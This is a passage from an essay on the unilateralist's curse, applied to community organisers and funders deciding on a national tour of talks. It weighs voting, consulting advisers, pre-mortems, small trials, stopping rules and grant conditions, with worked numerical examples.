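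The last approach is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The organiser can go on arguing for the tour but lets the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a deliberately silly rule would help, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. Height has nothing to do with judgement, but under this rule the most optimistic person no longer decides every time. The five groups would do better to choose whoever knows the press best.

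The table compares these approaches for five people who consider the same mix of good and harmful projects used earlier to find the best bar.

| How the five decide | Average good done per proposal |
|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | $21,000 |
| One of them decides for all | $28,000 |
| Each uses the best bar, without talking | $33,000 |
| Majority vote | $35,000 |
| They pool their estimates | $36,000 |
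| They know the true value | $40,000 |

A vote gives nearly all the benefit of pooling estimates, even though each person says only yes or no. This assumes that the five people make independent errors and abide by the result.

### Existing rules, real votes and imagined votes

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several norms for people who defer. One is to follow existing laws and customs where these would prevent the curse if everyone followed them. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The five groups may already have a custom of telling one another before they approach the national press. If so, the organiser could follow it.

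Existing rules can move the problem without solving it. If each country makes its own law about a risky technology, the most optimistic country will allow it. Likewise, if five groups each have a careful approval process, whether the tour happens depends on the group whose process is the most favourable. Rules can also put a biased person in charge.

If no suitable rule exists, people can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

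A majority vote is simpler. The organiser would ask the other groups to vote on the tour, and would then accept the result and encourage them to do the same. A single very optimistic or very pessimistic group then can't decide the matter alone.

If a vote is impractical, the organiser can imagine one and go ahead only if most of the others would probably approve. This adds almost nothing unless the organiser knows something about their opinions. In the model, an organiser who estimates that the tour would do $100,000 worth of good should expect the other groups' estimates to average about $50,000, and so predict that they would vote yes. Anyone with a favourable estimate would make the same prediction, so the most optimistic group would still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the norm depends on optimists recognising their own optimism.

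Groups can also bargain. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes one organisation that wants to start a movement for AI rights and another that wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both would rather take a patient technical approach than have the two campaigns run at once, so they can agree to take that approach together. The other four groups could similarly offer to help the organiser with a training course if the organiser postponed the tour. Bargaining takes longer than voting, but it gives the losing side a reason to keep the agreement.

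### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues' norm gives a vote to everyone who could start the project. These voters are fairly easy to identify, but the norm can favour people who like the idea. Suppose ten people once thought about running a national tour. Seven decided it would do harm and dropped it, while three gathered speakers and press contacts. A vote among those ready to run a tour would be three to nil in favour, even though all ten together would have voted seven to three against.

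One reason to include people whom the project would affect is moral. A tour of public talks, for example, could change how officials receive a policy researcher who has never organised a public event. But that researcher may know little about public talks, and a vote open to everyone affected could include thousands of people who have never thought about the question. Limiting the vote to people with relevant knowledge would help, if the groups could agree on who has it.

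There is also a reason to exclude a group from the vote if it will run the tour whatever the result. That group would influence the others without giving anything up. Excluding it rewards groups that agree to be bound by the result, though it doesn't stop the tour.

The most workable set of voters for the organiser is probably the five groups plus a few people who deal with the press or officials and would have to live with the consequences. The groups should choose these people before anyone knows how they would vote, so that the organiser can't keep adding supporters until the vote favours the tour.

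### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues raise the strongest objection to their own principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, the papers would have stayed secret.

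They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong, and that Ellsberg might have won a wider vote that included people outside the government. The second reply is weak unless there is a rule for choosing the voters, because almost any act would win a vote among some group of people.

In their most important reply, Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm. If most people in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have partly offset that error by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence. They think this bias toward deference has since weakened, at least in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality.

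Whether the principle helps therefore depends on how timid people already are. For five people under the earlier assumptions, the best bar is about $110,000. Suppose fear of criticism already keeps each of them from acting alone on a project they estimate to be worth less than that. They would miss a project worth $100,000 about 5% of the time and carry out one that does $100,000 of harm about 9% of the time. If they then read about the curse and raised their bars by another $110,000, they would carry out the harmful project 0.3% of the time but miss the good one 54% of the time. That would be a bad trade unless harmful projects were much more common or much larger than good ones.

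### Whether the curse is mostly good

David Hornbein took the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, published on LessWrong in April 2020. People were already discussing how the curse was presented. Three months earlier, Zhang (2020) had collected several short posts from the Effective Altruism Forum in *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse*.

Hornbein argues that people who want to act alone are already held back by reflexive conformity, loyalty to their friends and the risk of losing money or promotion if they dissent. Hornbein adds that better ways of doing things are hard to find, and that a general principle of conformity would be "just one more source of drag on progress". Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a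 minor part of them.

*Against Multilateralism* (2019) gives a modern example of the harm such resistance might do. Gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, could eliminate malaria much faster and more cheaply than any other method, but people fear the effects of releasing modified organisms. The essay also notes that acting alone often depends on wealth or technology, which extend one person's reach. A grant also extends a community builder's reach, on a smaller scale.

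Hornbein's historical examples are less helpful than they look, because the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. The examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Both defied people who did not want to save those they rescued. One commenter on the essay made the same point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, noting that many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The commenter thought the curse was more relevant to effective altruists, because most of them had come together over similar ideas about the common good.

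Ignaz Semmelweis, also on Hornbein's list, fits the model much better. In the 1840s he had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and far fewer mothers died. Many other doctors rejected his conclusions, though they also wanted their patients to live. But Semmelweis could try his idea in one clinic and count the deaths, whereas a national tour can't be tested as quickly or clearly.

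Other commenters argued that technology has made individual decisions more consequential. If one inventor had held back the machine gun, somebody else would have produced it a little later, but some future inventions could end civilisation or secure it, so one person's decision could have permanent effects. Another commenter replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own time. This disagreement is about inventions, and a tour of talks is very different from a new weapon. Hornbein's presumption in favour of acting is therefore reasonable for most community projects. It is weaker for projects whose harm organisers may not foresee, because Hornbein's exception covers only dangers that everyone already knows about.

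### When later checks do the work

Armstrong asks where society already deals with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing even if a computer flags possible side effects, because later stages exist to find such problems. Suppose any of five laboratories could put forward a harmful molecule, and the chance that at least one does is 58%, as in the basic model. If two later trials each independently catch 80% of harmful drugs, the molecule has only about a 2% chance of reaching patients, so too much optimism at the early stage does little damage.

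Markets work in a similar way. An entrepreneur is probably wrong to think that a new idea will succeed, but society benefits when many people try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing: with rare disasters, weak regulation or new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, since governments in the 1920s could do little to detect or control pollution.

Armstrong mentions future AI as a case that combines all of these conditions. He means the technology itself, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to people who give talks about it, but the question of who would catch a mistake later still does. Students can leave a bad reading group, and an editor can reject a bad article. If the organiser's tour misleads a minister, nobody has the job of noticing and correcting it, so the organiser has more reason to look for mistakes beforehand.

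### Ten advisers who share one opinion

Asking many people for advice helps much less if they all defer to the same few leaders. Suppose an organiser has a favourable impression of the tour that is 75% likely to be right. Ten advisers think it would do harm. If each adviser had reached that view independently, with the same accuracy, the odds against the tour would be almost 20,000 to one. If all ten were repeating the view of one leader, who was also 75% likely to be right, the organiser would have one opinion for the tour and one against, so the odds would be even.

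Most cases fall between these extremes. If k advisers are equally accurate and ρ is the share of the variance in their errors that they have in common, their average opinion is worth the same as that of this many independent advisers:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ, the correlation between advisers' errors, is 0.8, ten advisers are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1.25. When ρ is 0.2, ten are about as informative as 3.6 independent ones. The organiser would learn more from two people with different sources of information than from another twenty in the same circle.

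Shared opinions can also make an independent minority look reckless. One commenter on Hornbein's essay imagined a society in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so the guru's followers seem to have wide support and anyone who disagrees seems to be acting alone. In a group of 20, eighteen people might repeat a leader's objection to a project while two others independently conclude that the leader is wrong. A vote would go eighteen to two against the project, but if the three original judgements were equally reliable, the evidence would favour it two to one.

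The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". They should form their own opinions so that the group can learn from them, then decide together on important actions. A group that treats disagreement itself as dangerous would lose the information that makes a vote useful. Deferring to a leader can still be sensible when that person knows far more than anyone else, but the organiser should then ask the leader directly for reasons.

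### Asking people who are likely to disagree

The quickest practical step is to consult someone who has a good chance of saying no to the project. For a national tour, this person might be a policy researcher who has spent years winning officials' trust. A conversation takes an hour or two, and the adviser may point out a problem that nobody in the organiser's group could have seen.

How the organiser uses the advice matters as much as whom they ask. In the basic model, averaging their estimate with one independent adviser's would cut the chance of launching a tour that does $100,000 worth of harm from 16% to about 8%. The chance of dropping a tour that does $100,000 worth of good would fall by the same amount. If the adviser had a veto instead, the harmful tour would go ahead less than 3% of the time, but the good one would be dropped 29% of the time. A veto may be right for a first approach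 to a government, but averaging makes more sense for an ordinary tour. The organiser should tell the adviser whether they are being asked for an estimate or a veto.

### Finding out why nobody has done it

An organiser should also ask whether other people have had the idea and dropped it. Aaron Scher's *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, a guide with examples from AI safety and community building, lists reasons why others may not have acted. They may have expected harm, never considered the project, valued its results differently, or thought they could do more good elsewhere. Someone may also be trying it already but keeping quiet about it to protect their reputation.

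If four people held back from a project because they expected harm, that is strong evidence against it, as the example of the five scientists showed. But if only one of the four expected harm and the other three were too busy, an organiser who was 75% confident in the tour should still be 50% confident.

The search takes more work than asking a single adviser, because abandoned ideas seldom leave a public record. The organiser may have to contact a dozen people, and some may not want to criticise a colleague who is still working on something similar. Scher adds that when people can't explain their reasons because the information is dangerous, the organiser should probably trust them. That advice is sound for instructions for making a virus, but an unexplained warning about a tour of talks is much less persuasive, since most reputational harms are safe to describe.

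If people disagree mainly about timing, the organiser can correct for the curse by waiting longer than seems best. In the earlier example of a first approach to a government, each of the four people would need to wait about a year longer than they thought best. Waiting that long has a large downside if the opportunity could be lost, or if one of the four doesn't wait.

### Inviting criticism before launch

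Criticism works best before the organiser has booked halls and announced speakers. One method is a pre-mortem, in which people assume the project has failed and explain how. Someone reluctant to call the tour a bad idea may find it easier to describe how bad press ruined it. Critics can also check the plan's main assumptions, look for considerations it omits and repeat the evaluation using a different method.

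*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates the possible benefit with the ten organisations that each misjudge a difficult decision 10% of the time. The essay assumes that criticism from an organisation's own staff cuts its error rate by three percentage points and that outside criticism cuts it by another four, leaving 3%. The table shows the effect on the whole group.

| Who invites criticism | Chance that none of the ten acts wrongly |
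|---|---|
| Nobody | 35% |
| All ten, from their own staff only | 48% |
| Five of the ten, from staff and outsiders | 51% |
| All ten, from staff and outsiders | 74% |

Nobody has measured these reductions. They would probably be smaller if the same outsider criticised every plan, because that person's oversights would affect every organisation. The table also shows that most of the benefit disappears when half of the organisations skip the criticism, so careful organisations can't protect the group alone.

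Critics can be wrong too. If their objections led each organisation to independently reject 20% of good projects, and any of ten organisations could run a given project, all ten would reject a good one only about once in ten million cases. If only one organisation could run it, the field would lose one good project in five. An organiser with a widely available idea can therefore tolerate harsh critics, but one with a rare skill should be slower to give up.

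Outside criticism also takes critics several hours, and small projects rarely pay them for that time. A grant of a few hundred dollars for two good critics would be cheap compared with most tours.

### Trying it small first

A small trial is most useful when the full project would be hard to undo. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) gives two examples of such decisions from effective altruism: making the movement's brand explicitly political, and growing large. A group that endorses a party can withdraw the endorsement, but people may still associate the group with that party. A group that grows from 20 members to 500 can't easily become small again.

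Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. Economists have a related concept, quasi-option value, for decisions that are made under uncertainty and hard to reverse. The OECD adds the condition that there must be a chance to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a tour of ten cities has a 60% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and a 40% chance of doing $200,000 worth of harm. Its expected value is minus $20,000, so the organiser shouldn't launch it. A trial in one city would cost $5,000 and do $2,000 worth of harm on average. If the trial correctly showed whether the tour would do good or harm 80% of the time, and the organiser continued to the other nine cities only after a favourable result, the plan would be worth about $22,000. If the trial was right only 60% of the time, the plan would be worth about minus $3,000, and the organiser should drop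 it.

The organiser would quickly learn from a trial in one city whether audiences understood the speaker, but might never learn whether an official who read about the talk became less willing to meet researchers. The trial also has to be small in its effects, and a single talk that goes viral may reach more people than the tour would have.

Waiting can mean losing the chance to act. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* describes a common argument that people should hold off on an irreversible act if they could still do it later, even if it would be good to act now. Often they can't do it later. For example, a government may be drafting its AI law this year, and the chance to explain the risks to its officials may not return. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, because some effects fade unless people renew them, and organisers can correct others if they try.

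### Agreeing when to stop

Organisers become attached to their projects, and early signs of trouble are usually ambiguous, so it helps to decide before the launch what would end the tour and who would make that judgement. They might agree to stop the tour if an outside reviewer finds a serious factual error in two talks, or if two people who work with officials report complaints about it.

A stopping rule can be too sensitive. Suppose each city has a 10% chance of producing a bad report even though the tour is doing good. If one bad report ended the tour, the tour would have a 35% chance of completing all ten cities. This is a spoiler case spread over time, since one bad report out of ten is enough to stop the tour. If the rule required two bad reports, the chance of completing the tour would rise to 74%. But a harmful tour that drew a bad report in 60% of cities would continue for three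 or four cities on average, instead of one or two.

The rule also makes the project harder to run. Speakers may not commit to dates that the organiser could cancel, and staff may prefer a job that is certain to last. The rule would be wasted effort for an evening reading group, since people can stop attending.

### What a funder can do besides refuse

Funders can make these steps easier by naming the harm they fear, because an applicant told only of "high downside risk" doesn't know what to change or dispute. For example, a funder could write that "officials at the only ministry that handles AI may associate the subject with a demand they consider impossible." The applicant could then drop the demand, leave that ministry out or explain why the fear is mistaken.

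Explaining refusals takes staff time, and some applicants will argue. A fund that turned a project down before checking it for harm can write that the project looked like poor value, without mentioning risk. The next funder would then know not to treat the refusal as a warning.

A funder can also pay to reduce the danger, as Hilton urged, and this can turn a net-negative project into a good one. Suppose a campaign aimed at legislators has a 60% chance of doing $100,000 of good and a 15% chance of doing $500,000 of harm, for an expected value of minus $15,000 before the cost of the grant. If spending $15,000 on an experienced spokesperson and a careful review of the materials cut the chance of harm to 5%, the expected value would rise to $20,000 after subtracting that expense.

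Grant conditions help ensure that the applicant takes such precautions. The funder might pay for a trial first and release the rest of the money after a named reviewer has approved the materials, or might fund public talks on condition that the applicant doesn't approach ministers. Conditions work best on things the funder can observe. Nobody can easily check what an applicant says in a private meeting, and the funder loses most of its influence once it has made the last payment. Different funders' conditions can also conflict, for instance if one wants a large audience and another wants no press.

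The decision is harder when the precautions help but don't make the project good. If the same $15,000 cut the chance of harm only to 10%, the campaign's expected value would be minus $5,000. But if refused, the applicant may get money elsewhere and run the original version, which has an expected value of minus $15,000. If the chance of that is above one in three, a conditional grant does less harm on average than a refusal.

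Funders should be very wary of this argument, because acting on it can make its premise true. If five funders each expect one of the others to pay, all five will offer money for a project that none of them thinks is good, and it will go ahead even though nobody overestimated it. A funder should first ask the others what they plan to do. If they would all refuse, the applicant can't get the money elsewhere, and the reason for the conditional grant no longer applies.
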